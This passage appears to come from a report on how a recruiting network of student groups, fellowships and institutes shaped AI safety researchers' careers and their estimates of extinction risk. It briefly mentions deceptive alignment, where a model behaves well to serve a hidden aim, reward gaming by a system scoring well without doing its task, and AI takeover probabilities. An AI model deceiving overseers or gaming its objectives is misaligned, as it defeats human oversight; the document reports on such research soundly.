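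John Wentworth relied less on the network for his ideas, though it gave him colleagues and an income. He had heard of AI safety at college but spent five years as a data scientist, and became interested in the nature of agency for its own sake in that time. In 2018 he quit his job at a start-up, and MIRI researchers happened to publish a series of essays that closely resembled some of his private work. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, which describes the paths of eleven people, says that he attended the MIRI Summer Fellows Program that year and by autumn had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective-altruist grantmaker.

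Paul Christiano assumed that advanced AI would probably resemble existing systems, and he tried to find ways of training such systems safely. Many people at MIRI looked for other foundations because they thought that ordinary machine learning, scaled up, was very unlikely to produce a system anyone could align. In one of Christiano's proposals, amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and passing them to copies of an AI assistant. The developers then train the assistant to match the combined answer. After many rounds, it should behave like a huge organisation of people thinking the question through. In a related proposal, debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

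William Saunders came to this work after reading rationalist and effective-altruist material at college. He spent a year and a half at Google, attended the MIRI Summer Fellows Program and interned at the Future of Humanity Institute. He then started a doctorate but dropped out and moved to the Bay Area to work on amplification and debate at Ought, a research non-profit. He later joined OpenAI's alignment team. Gabriel Wu, of the Harvard dining-hall group, worked with Christiano's Alignment Research Center before OpenAI hired him. Christiano announced in September 2026 that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's non-profit, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

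Evan Hubinger has belonged to both camps. He read the Sequences around the time he started college, and later ran the effective-altruist club at Harvey Mudd College in California. At an EA Global conference he met people from MIRI, who invited him to do a programming internship. While an intern, he attended the Summer Fellows Program, where he and other participants started *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about what happens if training on one goal produces a system that pursues another. The paper led to conversations with Christiano, who invited him to apply for an internship at OpenAI, and Hubinger used what he learned there in his research back at MIRI. He then moved to Anthropic, where MATS's *Evan Hubinger* lists him as head of alignment stress-testing. By September 2026, Fortune (2026) was calling him the company's alignment science lead.

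MIRI and Christiano's circle disagreed about which research was worth doing, but they recruited from the same pool of people. Wentworth, Saunders and Hubinger all went through the same summer programme and left with different research agendas. People recruited through the same channel could evidently still disagree about methods, at least if they already agreed that the alignment problem was serious.

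### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a group at UC Berkeley led by Stuart Russell. Its best-known idea is that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and should learn it from their behaviour.

In 2016 Alex Turner read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction in which Yudkowsky teaches the ideas of the Sequences. Turner read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2017, while he was a doctoral student in AI working on something unrelated to safety. He worked through mathematics from MIRI's reading guide, attended a CFAR workshop and sought out safety researchers. CHAI accepted him as an intern in 2018. He changed his doctoral topic and his supervisor despite considerable pressure from his university.

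Stephen Casper was interested in effective altruism from high school and joined the effective altruism club at his university. *Superintelligence* led him to switch from biology to machine learning, and he interned at CHAI before starting a doctorate at MIT. He also helped train another recruit, Max Nadeau, in practical machine learning while Nadeau was in college.

Vael Gates joined the network through an academic laboratory, whereas Casper had gone from the network to the laboratory. Gates began a neuroscience doctorate at Berkeley in 2016 and found CHAI through an interest in computer models of thought. People there introduced Gates to effective altruism, the rationalists and AI safety. A survey that asked only whether people knew these communities would not distinguish Gates from Casper. Gates has since worked on social science and community-building, and doesn't claim to be an AI safety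 researcher.

### Redwood Research and Apollo Research

Redwood has taken people from two generations of recruitment. Shlegeris, its chief executive, came from MIRI and AIRCS, while Kaufman and Nadeau came through the later student groups, retreats and fellowships. A person's place in a school can be temporary, as Nadeau has since moved to Coefficient Giving.

Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo eight years after somebody handed him a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022 he received a personal grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He told Bergal that until then he had worried about whether leaving a stable career was financially responsible, and that the grant left him with "no excuse".

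He paused his doctorate and joined MATS in early 2023, with Hubinger as his mentor. There he decided that the biggest danger was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it has worked out that good behaviour serves some other aim. As far as he could see, nobody was building tests for it, and Apollo's first purpose was to build them. He found some of its first staff at MATS, and people in the Bay Area encouraged him to try even if it might fail. AI safety philanthropists provided the initial funding. He says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

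A book from a stranger first led Hobbhahn towards founding Apollo, but it would not have been enough on its own. He says the people he looked up to as a student were already thinking about AI safety and also pushed him towards it. His preparation was otherwise quite conventional, and he could have taken an ordinary industry job after his doctorate.

MATS in turn owes much of its present form to a recruit, Ryan Kidd. He read Yudkowsky's fan fiction and LessWrong at high school in Australia but did not expect human-level AI soon. During a physics doctorate he helped run the effective-altruist group at the University of Queensland, and he worried first about climate change, then about nuclear winter and, after reading Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, about AI. Two research groups turned him down, but he got into the MATS pilot and flew to Berkeley for the Icecone retreat, where he met Holden Karnofsky,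 Shlegeris and others. While training under Wentworth, he sent one of the organisers a document on how to improve the programme. The organisers invited him to help run it, and he has led it with Christian Smith since late 2022.

Kidd ranks the student group as the most important influence on him, followed by *The Precipice* and then Icecone. He ranks his time as a MATS researcher last, but it put him in a position to shape the careers of hundreds of others, and counting how many people named each channel can't measure that effect. The same is true of the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, two of whose alumni, Wentworth and Hubinger, mentored the man who now directs MATS and the man who founded Apollo.

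### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Neel Nanda has worked on safety at both companies. He read the same fan fiction at fourteen and went to a European summer camp on rationality at seventeen or eighteen. His friends at Cambridge were effective altruists. After university he did three internships in a year, at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and CHAI. He doesn't think much of the work he produced, but he learned from the internships that he could get a job in AI safety. Anthropic then hired him, and while working under Chris Olah he found that mechanistic interpretability suited him. He now works on it at Google DeepMind, where Turner also went to work.

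Ethan Perez, who later joined Anthropic, was less involved in the community's social side. He had been good at competitive mathematics, studied computer science and was looking for a way to use it when he came across 80,000 Hours. The organisation's *Ethan Perez* describes him as also re-examining his religious faith at the time. In one-to-one advising, he discussed whether AI's long-term effects should decide his career. The idea of debate between AI systems especially appealed to him, and he took an internship at Mila, an AI research centre in Quebec. He found his reason to choose safety through the network, but most of his later training came from academic machine learning, including a doctorate at New York University.

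These careers show that both companies hired from the network for senior safety work, but not what proportion of their safety staff came that way. People also move between the companies, as Nanda did, so a few well-connected researchers can appear in the histories of several schools and make the network look larger than it is.

### People who came another way

Russell is the clearest exception among the schools' leaders. He had taught AI at Berkeley for more than a decade and had already co-written the field's standard textbook when Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI's predecessor. He later spoke at effective-altruist events and took on students from the movement, but he didn't need it to bring him into AI research or give him a place to do it.

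Ondrej Bajgar's concern about AI grew mostly out of his work at a company, though his first safety post came through the network. He studied mathematics, read a popular blog post that persuaded him AI would be hugely important, and taught himself machine learning, but not safety. He then worked on language understanding at IBM Watson. He went to the big AI conferences for work and gradually came to feel that the field was moving fast and that few people were thinking about the long-term effects. He joined a programme at the Future of Humanity Institute only after this.

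Even Gates and Bajgar ended up in touch with the community. All eleven people interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher* were familiar with effective altruism or rationalism, and most were active in one or both. The interviewer warns that they were not a random sample. Someone who has never met anyone in the network is unlikely to appear in an interview series on the Effective Altruism Forum, or among the people a grantmaker asks for testimonials.

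For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 researchers from a wide range of employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Carnegie Mellon University. They found virtually all of them by posting on LessWrong. A survey like this is useful for learning what LessWrong readers think, but it would miss a safety researcher at Meta who never reads the forum.

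Many safety researchers probably entered the field without going through these channels. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, 97.1% of which appeared at machine-learning and language-processing venues. Interpretability makes up 34.9% of them, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) 19.3% and alignment training 18.2%. Hardly any deal with catastrophic risk. A doctoral student could write a paper on any of the three main topics because a supervisor suggested it or the subject was fashionable, without having heard of the Bay Area networks.

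*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found 4,564 people who had written at least two papers in AI safety or AI ethics. That is nearly fourteen times the number in the foundation's 2023 survey, though many of the 4,564 work only on ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) draws on papers from 35 laboratories, including MIRI and Redwood as well as Google Research, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute.

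Publication records don't show how an author came to the subject. Hubinger and Perez write technical papers too, and an insider who is worried about extinction may leave out the word to get a paper past reviewers. The network's share also depends on how safety is defined, and a wider definition probably makes it smaller. Someone who works on stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous advice counts as a safety researcher in these totals but might not at MIRI.

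80,000 Hours itself attributes part of the field's recent growth to the arrival of advanced language models, which made many people who had never joined a student group curious about AI. Nobody has published even a rough breakdown of how most researchers who entered the field after 2022 got there.

The network fed every school in the sense that each of these seven took in people through it, some of them in senior positions. MIRI, Redwood and Apollo depended on it more heavily, since their leaders came up through the network's own programmes or had run them. CHAI grew up around an established professor, took many of its recruits from the network, and sent at least one person back. The network supplied some of the most visible safety researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but its share of the whole staff is unknown. To estimate it, someone would have to draw names at random from the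 companies' safety papers and ask each author how they came to work there.

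## How a recruiting network can change what its members believe

Suppose a student puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% when she joins a university reading group. Two years later she works in Berkeley, most of her friends are alignment researchers, and she says 30%. Her colleagues give similar numbers. At least four processes could have produced this agreement, including the network teaching its members to think this way, and they give an outsider different reasons to trust or doubt the number.

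### Four routes to the same opinion

Selection can make a group agree without changing anyone's mind. Most of the student's colleagues may have said 30% before they met anyone in the field, while classmates who thought the subject was science fiction never came to the reading group.

A network can persuade a member by giving her a reason to change her view. For example, a student reads about an AI system that earned a high score without doing its task. She can't see how developers would catch a cleverer system doing the same, so she raises her estimate of the risk.

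Deference means adopting another person's conclusion without checking the reasoning. For example, a researcher might move her estimate towards 30% because her mentor, who has thought about the question for ten years, says 30%. People often defer to doctors and engineers, usually with good results, partly because bad advice soon has visible effects, such as a patient getting sicker or a bridge failing.

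Conformity means voicing or adopting a view to keep one's standing. The student says 30% at lunch because a lower number might make her look ill-informed to someone who could offer her a job. She may still privately believe 5%, or she may come to believe what she has been saying.

| Process | What one would expect to find | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Members held much the same views before they met the network | Ask people at first contact, including those who never join |
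| Persuasion | Views move after people meet an argument | Ask for the argument and the best objection to it, then see whether a refutation moves them back |
| Deference | Views move after people learn what someone they trust believes | See whether they follow when that person changes position without giving a reason |
| Conformity | People tell colleagues one thing and believe another | Compare named answers with anonymous ones, or members with people who have left |

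People can find it hard to tell whether they have been persuaded or are deferring to someone. Sam Clarke, who studied deference on the Effective Altruism Forum, started a discussion of the problem in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022). In that discussion, adopting someone's argument because it is convincing does not count as deferring. One reader replied that people often hear that AI is a certain number of years away for certain technical reasons, and think they are weighing the reasons when they are trusting the speaker. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments, or never have heard them. Another participant admitted making this mistake many times.

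A third reader proposed an experiment in which the organisers would ask people for the probability that a claim about AI is true, show them someone else's estimate, and ask again. The other estimate would come from a specialist, an academic in another field or a layperson, so the organisers could measure how much people changed their answers in response to each.

Records of what people believed before and after joining would help most, but they would not settle whether the network changed those beliefs. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that, without strong assumptions, an observer generally can't separate three reasons why friends might behave alike: similar people become friends, friends influence each other, and people's own traits affect what they do. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects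 from observational data* (2017) illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and who then gain weight because of their injuries. Someone who saw only the friendship and the weight gain might conclude that one student had influenced the other.

Friends also live through the same events. Adam Kaufman was making friends in AI safety at Harvard while he watched language models improve, so his growing sense of urgency could have come from the models, the friends or both. The Carnegie Mellon student's notes from before and after a retreat show that the student's views changed, so selection can't be the whole explanation. We can't tell from the notes whether the talks or the company of other attendees caused the change.

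A fellowship could better test whether it changes its members' beliefs by using a comparison group. For summer 2026, MATS made no offer to 63 applicants whom at least one mentor's group had ranked. It could ask applicants like these, and those it accepts, how likely they think a catastrophe is when they apply and again a year later. If both groups' estimates changed by the same amount, the fellowship probably didn't cause the change. The comparison would still be imperfect, since mentors presumably preferred the applicants who got in, and some of the others would join the network another way.

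### An invented example of selection

Selection can have a large effect. Suppose 10,000 people hear the case for worrying about AI. The figures here, including the rates at which people join, are invented.

| Estimate of the risk | People who hear the case | Share who join | Number who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| 30% | 1,500 | 4% | 60 |
| 70% | 500 | 10% | 50 |
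| All | 10,000 | 1.36% | 136 |

Among the 10,000 people, the median estimate of the danger is 1% and the mean is 10.6%. Among the 136 who join, the median is 30% and the mean is about 40%. The estimates are higher in the second group because people who thought the danger was greater were more willing to spend their careers on it, not because anyone changed their mind or turned a sceptic away.

The joining rates in this example differ a hundredfold between the least and the most worried. If the rates were closer together, at 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 3%, 95 people would join, and their median would be 10% and their mean about 23%. The group would still be much more worried than the population it came from, so the direction of the effect does not depend on the exact rates, though its size does.

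Later steps in recruitment can add to this effect. If employers in the first version hire all 50 people who put the risk at 70% and half of everyone else, they end up with 93 people, and the median estimate rises from 30% to 70%. An employer could do this without asking applicants for their estimates, by favouring those who seem unusually committed. Anna Salamon's choice of workshop guests could have had a similar effect.

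In the network of 136, about four people in five put the risk at 30% or more, compared with one in five in the wider population. A newcomer who treats the people around her as a fair sample of informed opinion will think that most people who have considered the question are very worried. If she raises her own estimate as a result, she is deferring to a majority that selection created. She won't meet the people who never joined, 1,890 of them just as worried and 7,974 less worried.

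### Why 59 opinions can count as three

Agreement among many people is good evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each person's estimate differs from the truth by a random error, and let v be the variance of these errors, meaning their average squared size. If n people's errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of the n estimates has variance v/n. If each pair of errors has a positive correlation r, they cancel less, and the variance is (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). *Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2024) starts from this result.

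To find how many independent opinions would do equally well, set v/m equal to that variance and solve for m:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derived the same expression as the number of times more informative a group is than one of its members. For 59 opinions, it gives these results:

| Average correlation r | 59 opinions count as | Most that any number of opinions could count as |
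|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.3 could arise if 30% of the variance came from a mistake that everyone shared and the rest from people's individual mistakes. Averaging cancels out the individual mistakes but leaves the shared one. Ten such opinions count as about 2.7 independent ones, and the other 49 together add only about half of one.

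The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation, although for a plain average the mean correlation across pairs is enough. Kahn's version also assumes that people's estimates follow bell curves when expressed as log-odds, a scale that stretches out probabilities near 0 and 100%. He corrects for any known bias before combining the estimates. That correction is very important here because if everyone in a network overestimates the risk by ten percentage points for the same reason, 59 opinions will average ten points too high, and the formula won't reveal the error.

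Measuring r would take many questions with known answers, to see whether people tend to get the same ones wrong. Close agreement on one question isn't enough, because people might agree by all being right. The 0.3 is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for alignment researchers.

Under Kahn's rule, how far a listener should change her mind also depends on whether the opinions she hears are independent. Suppose she starts at 50%, and two well-calibrated forecasters, whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, tell her 70% and 80%. If they worked independently, she should end at about 90%, higher than either forecast, because each forecaster has evidence that the other lacks. If their correlation is 0.95, she should end at about 76%. In Kahn's simulations with ten artificial experts, a method that treated correlated experts as independent scored much worse as the number of experts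 and their correlation rose. A newcomer who makes the same mistake can become less accurate as she asks more people.

Conversation can make the problem worse when a few people do most of the talking. Fernandes gives an example with three forecasters who guess 1, 3 and 5, for an average of 3. The forecaster who guessed 5 talks to both of the others, who don't talk to each other. Each person then averages their own guess with those they have heard and reports the result. The reports are 3, 4 and 3, which average 3.33. If the forecaster who guessed 1 had been the one talking to both of the others, the average would have fallen to 2.67.

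The effect grows with the number of listeners. If one person talks to twenty others who don't talk to each other, her original guess makes up about 48% of the average of all 21 reports, and each of the others' guesses makes up less than 3%. Fernandes proves that among sparsely connected networks, a star-shaped one like this distorts the result most, while one in which everyone has the same number of contacts distorts it least. Unlike real people, his forecasters talk only once and give equal weight to every guess they hear. But the model shows how a well-connected person can dominate a group's opinion without pressing anyone to agree.

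One participant in the discussion of Clarke's post described a real chain of this kind from 2018. More than a dozen people had told this person that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. When asked why, they said that clever people they trusted were saying so. A couple of those clever people had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, so the dozen opinions amounted to little more than one. The participant had forgotten what the milestone was, but remembered that Hassabis was right and AI reached it about a year later.

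### Whom forum users defer to

Clarke suspected that most people who quoted a date for advanced AI had not worked it out themselves, and that all the community's knowledge on the subject might come from about ten people. If so, members would become overconfident, because they would keep hearing the same few views and count each repetition as new evidence. In October 2022 he asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong to name, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines, and 91 people answered.

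Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written a long report on the question. Each was named at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, came next, along with Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Each of these four was named roughly twice as often as anyone below them, or more. The results barely changed when a first choice counted for three points, a second for two and a third for one.

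Even these few people's views were not fully independent. Clarke and a colleague, McCaffary, also tried grouping Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because they thought the three relied on similar assumptions or arguments. All three had ties to Open Philanthropy. A forum user who consulted them would have been right to count their views as fewer than three independent opinions, though probably more than one.

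Anyone could answer the survey, so the 91 respondents were not a representative sample, and people who think a lot about timelines had more reason to take part. The survey recorded whom each respondent deferred to, but not how much or why. It also has no data on what respondents believed before they started deferring, so it can't show how far anyone's views moved.

The large number who named themselves is especially hard to interpret. Clarke let respondents decide how much thinking made a view their own. Commenters pointed out that these circles admire independent thought, so people might claim it even in an anonymous survey, or persuade themselves that they had done more of it than they had. One respondent could not remember whether they had claimed an independent view but thought it likely. Looking back, they described their view as a mix of confusion, disagreements with other people's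 methods, and intuitions picked up at least partly from the people around them. They thought Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced them more than the forecasters' methods justified. If other respondents were in the same position, the survey understates deference.

Respondents mostly trusted people inside the network. One commenter was surprised that so few deferred to surveys of AI researchers, but approved, because many researchers had given inconsistent answers and expertise in building AI does not make someone a good forecaster. Under Clarke's original post, another reader warned of "anti-deference", the habit of rejecting a view because of who holds it. He gave the example of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that current methods will lead to human-level AI. Members of the network who expect Marcus to be wrong may treat his doubts as a reason to expect advanced AI sooner.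 The reader also thought the community ignored whole fields relevant to timelines, including mainstream cognitive science and the history of technology.

Another reader concluded from the results that a person who talked to many people about timelines could shift the community's beliefs more than the reader had expected.

### Jessica Taylor at MIRI

Jessica Taylor, who turned down a machine-learning job at Google to work as a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, describes something similar in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (October 2021). She recalls somebody joking at a conference in early 2017 about a "short timelines bug" going around, because a prominent researcher was convincing people that human-level AI was close. The leaders of MIRI and CFAR shortened their timelines too. One person told her he had noticed that his estimates only ever got shorter, so he decided to make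 the whole change at once.

Taylor disagreed with what she calls the party line on timelines, and says that people put quite a lot of effort into changing her mind. Someone in the community told her that if she doubted that advanced AI was near, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. That person was asking her to defer and making it sound arrogant to refuse. She later added that Yudkowsky himself would strongly object to the argument.

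Taylor also wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. By her account, others discouraged her because an open discussion among rationalists might speed up AI and so make it more dangerous. If that is right, even colleagues who felt no pressure would have weighed the arguments for short timelines without seeing her arguments against them.

Taylor did not give up her view of timelines, so her story is better evidence that she was pressured than that the pressure worked. But in a follow-up that December, *Occupational Infohazards*, she says MIRI coerced her into accepting another part of the outlook, the belief that her own actions might do immense harm. She had a psychotic episode in October 2017 and thinks her working environment contributed to it. She also suspects that MIRI would not have hired her if she had been inclined to trust her own judgement over an organisation's.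 If so, the hiring process selected for people who were easier to influence.

Despite her criticisms, she says she did some of her best research at MIRI, found the work great fun for a time, made many of her friends through the community, and doesn't regret choosing it.

Several people disputed Taylor's version. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, thought she was truthfully reporting her experience as she remembered it but had misunderstood some of their conversations. He remembered one argument about timelines as an ordinary disagreement, in which Taylor expected no human-level AI in their lifetimes and he answered that such confidence would require positive knowledge that nobody had. He said he had tried hard to relieve any pressure she felt. Taylor replied that she was not accusing him of deliberate coercion, and she corrected several passages.

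The two accounts may be more compatible than they seem. Soares could have offered an argument in good faith, and Taylor could still have found it hard to treat it as only an argument because it came from the person who ran the institute.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought Taylor had left out the influence of another social circle, one hostile to MIRI and CFAR, and he blamed that circle for much of what happened to her. He later added that the man he had placed at its centre disputed this, and that they were still trying to work out the facts. Taylor disagreed with Alexander at length. Even in Alexander's account, a close group of friends had strongly affected what its members believed, though it was a different group.

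The argument continued under the follow-up, in a thread headed *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*. Soares called many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". Other critics complained that she presented her interpretations as facts, and one noted that she wrote that she had been coerced where others would say only that they had felt coerced. One reader thought fairly short timelines were justified but agreed with her that people's thinking about timelines was confused and that MIRI had lost something important around 2017.

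### Deference to Salamon at CFAR

A former CFAR employee, writing under a pseudonym in the debate over Taylor's first post, claimed that when Salamon came to expect advanced AI sooner, many staff and volunteers adopted her view almost overnight. Duncan Sabien, who ran the main workshops for about two years, had not seen this happen but did not rule it out. He had often seen ideas do well when Salamon found them interesting and do poorly when she didn't. He thought colleagues were freely choosing to trust her, and he had several times watched her try hard to stop people from fixating on her reactions.

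Salamon's own answer was more critical. She agreed that people had felt social pressure to defer to her judgement, and that this was a problem. She had not consciously set out to create that pressure, but she thought one of her habits had helped cause it. She would keep her opinion to herself, listen to how someone saw a question, and offer evidence against one of their assumptions. When they had adjusted their view, she would do it again. Eventually they would defer to her instead of holding stubborn opinions that she didn't know how to change, and on some level she had wanted that.

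The other person in such a conversation never sees Salamon's full reasoning and so can't check it. Each step looks like persuasion, because she offers evidence and they respond to it, but they mostly learn that she knows more than they do. A colleague who worked at CFAR from 2016 to 2020 rejected much of the pseudonymous account, yet he too said that early on he had been too willing to make big changes of direction at Salamon's suggestion without seeing for himself why they were right. He didn't think it had done him much harm, and he pointed out that young people often follow role models this way.

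These accounts are memories of small organisations from several years earlier, told by people who had reputations to protect or grievances to air. Salamon's admission is the most reliable part because it counts against her. It shows that people deferred at CFAR, but not how many alignment researchers hold their present views as a result.

### Shared evidence, and groups that notice something true

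Alignment researchers can answer that they agree because they have seen the same evidence. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives the example of financial consultants who base their recommendations on one dataset. Their advice will be similar even if they never meet. Similarly, researchers who read the same experiments on language models will tend to reach similar conclusions even if they don't live together.

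This is a good answer to the charge of groupthink, but it doesn't make the consultants' opinions independent. If the dataset is misleading, it will mislead all of them, so a client who has heard from one learns little by asking ten more and would do better to examine the data. When people rely on the same evidence, their agreement is about as trustworthy as that evidence, however many of them agree.

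Selection does not show that a group is wrong either. Suppose a few geologists notice small tremors near a volcano and volunteer to monitor it. They would be far more worried about an eruption than the average geologist, and the arithmetic of the invented example would apply to them, but they might also be the only people who had looked at the tremors. The 50 joiners who put the risk of AI at 70% could be the most anxious of the 10,000 or the best informed, and the table would look the same.

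Selection also affects opinion outside the network. A machine-learning professor who becomes convinced that AI is very dangerous may leave for a safety group, which makes the remaining faculty less worried on average. It would be unfair to discount the network's opinions because of selection while accepting those of, say, AI company executives at face value.

Some evidence suggests that the network noticed something true about the pace of AI. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls in her first Substack post that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines had to argue that very advanced AI was a real possibility in the near future. By the time she wrote the post, she thought that even the timelines people called long had become short. People who took rapid progress seriously early deserve some credit, whether they worked it out themselves or trusted someone who had.

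That credit extends only partly to the network's other assumptions, because a person can be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about what it will then do. Comparing a group's old forecasts with what happened, and with the forecasts of equally knowledgeable outsiders, is the best way to tell whether the group noticed something true or merely gathered people who agree. Researchers can do this for many predictions about AI's abilities, but not for estimates of extinction risk.

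## High estimates of existential risk

People inside the network give higher estimates of extinction risk than outsiders who know as much about AI. The size of the gap depends heavily on how the questions are worded, though, and some of the supposed outsiders also have ties to the network. Researchers cannot check the estimates against outcomes, but they can ask whether insiders were already worried when they arrived.

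### The Summit on Existential Security

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. In February 2026, ahead of that year's meeting, the organisers asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%.

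The answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half were between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. Pressure to agree usually makes answers more alike, so this spread suggests conformity has little effect on the exact number people give. There could still be pressure against very low numbers, since nobody answered below 5%.

Respondents disagreed partly over definitions. One put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another said it would not count as disempowerment if human preferences had a major influence on the future. The question also didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered virus that ended humanity would count. People who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation.

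Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected to how the organisers had chosen and prepared the respondents. He said they had heavily favoured people from one cluster of views, which he named after Constellation and Trajan House, an Oxford office building for effective-altruist organisations. They had then recommended memos by some of the most central people in that cluster, polled the attendees, and presented the results as the views of "leaders and key thinkers" in the whole field. He guessed that the cluster represents about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

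One of the organisers accepted that the guests leaned towards that cluster and thought this was fair for an event about existential risk. The organiser doubted that the memos had much influence, because many attendees had probably answered before reading them and many would have thought about these questions long before the survey. The organiser lacked full data on how many had answered before reading the memos.

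Richard Ngo, a researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thought this reply missed the point, because the cluster isn't the only group that cares about existential risk. He listed five others:

- MIRI and the people close to it;
- Pause AI, a protest movement that wants to halt the development of advanced AI;
- academic machine-learning researchers;
- people who study safety as a social and political problem involving many agents, among whom he counted himself and Kulveit;
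- Anthropic, which he considered more favourable to racing to build advanced AI.

An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had been decently represented. Ngo was more concerned that, at any meeting of this size, the answers of a few original thinkers are averaged with those of many other people. He would judge the Summit's diversity by whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus, and he expected it to do moderately well.

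These objections concern whom the 59 people represent, but they don't show that the average was too high. More guests from MIRI or Pause AI would probably have raised the average, and more academics would probably have lowered it. The organisers themselves warned of a more basic selection effect, since people who think existential risk is low rarely make a career of reducing it.

### What the questions count

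In the discussion of the Summit results, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, these imply roughly a 9% chance of extinction following a takeover in that decade. Shlegeris could therefore answer 35% in one survey and 9% in another, depending on whether the question was about takeover or extinction.

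The format of a question can matter even more, especially for people who seldom think about small probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. The median estimate fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when the researchers first showed people the odds of some rare events.

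Specialists are probably less easily swayed than this, but a comparison between two surveys still has to allow for differences in their questions and in the year people answered. The questions may differ in whether they count loss of control as well as extinction, whether they cover all causes or only AI, and how far into the future they extend.

### Machine-learning researchers

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. They randomly gave each person one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause this, whether the question had no deadline or covered only the next hundred years. It was 10% for the chance that people's inability to control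 advanced AI would cause it.

The third result is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Wording alone could therefore explain a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys.

The gap between the researchers and the Summit attendees is larger than that. On the hundred-year question, the closest match to the Summit's, the researchers' median was a fifth of the Summit median and equal to the lowest answer anyone gave there. The means are closer, at 16.2% for the researchers' question without a deadline and 34% for the Summit, because a minority of researchers are also very worried. Some of the remaining gap could come from the wider range of causes in the Summit question, or from more than two years of rapid AI progress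 between the surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* said in October 2025 that the results of a further round, held in 2024, were still to come.

The survey of these researchers was not fully independent of the network. Katja Grace, who leads the project, works at AI Impacts, which had its main office at Lightcone. The funding came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also paid for the Lightcone offices. Only 15% of the people contacted took part. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the true median is below 5% and the network's views are even further from ordinary opinion in the field.

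AI Impacts gives good reasons to doubt that this bias is large. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and the $50 payment gave people with no interest in the topic a reason to respond. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also 5% among those who had given the subject little or very little thought. People committed to AI safety therefore can't have produced the 5% figure, though the other 85% of researchers may think differently.

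Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace defends the survey on the grounds that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried, and even rough guesses are enough to refute this. Both can be right, since an answer of 5% may show that a researcher takes the danger seriously even if it is not a reliable estimate of the risk.

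Other surveys had similar results. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 524 authors gave a median probability of 2% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of human-level AI, such as extinction. In a 2022 survey, 36% of 327 language-processing researchers thought AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Many outsiders take the risk seriously, but they typically give estimates well below those at the Summit.

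### The forecasting tournament

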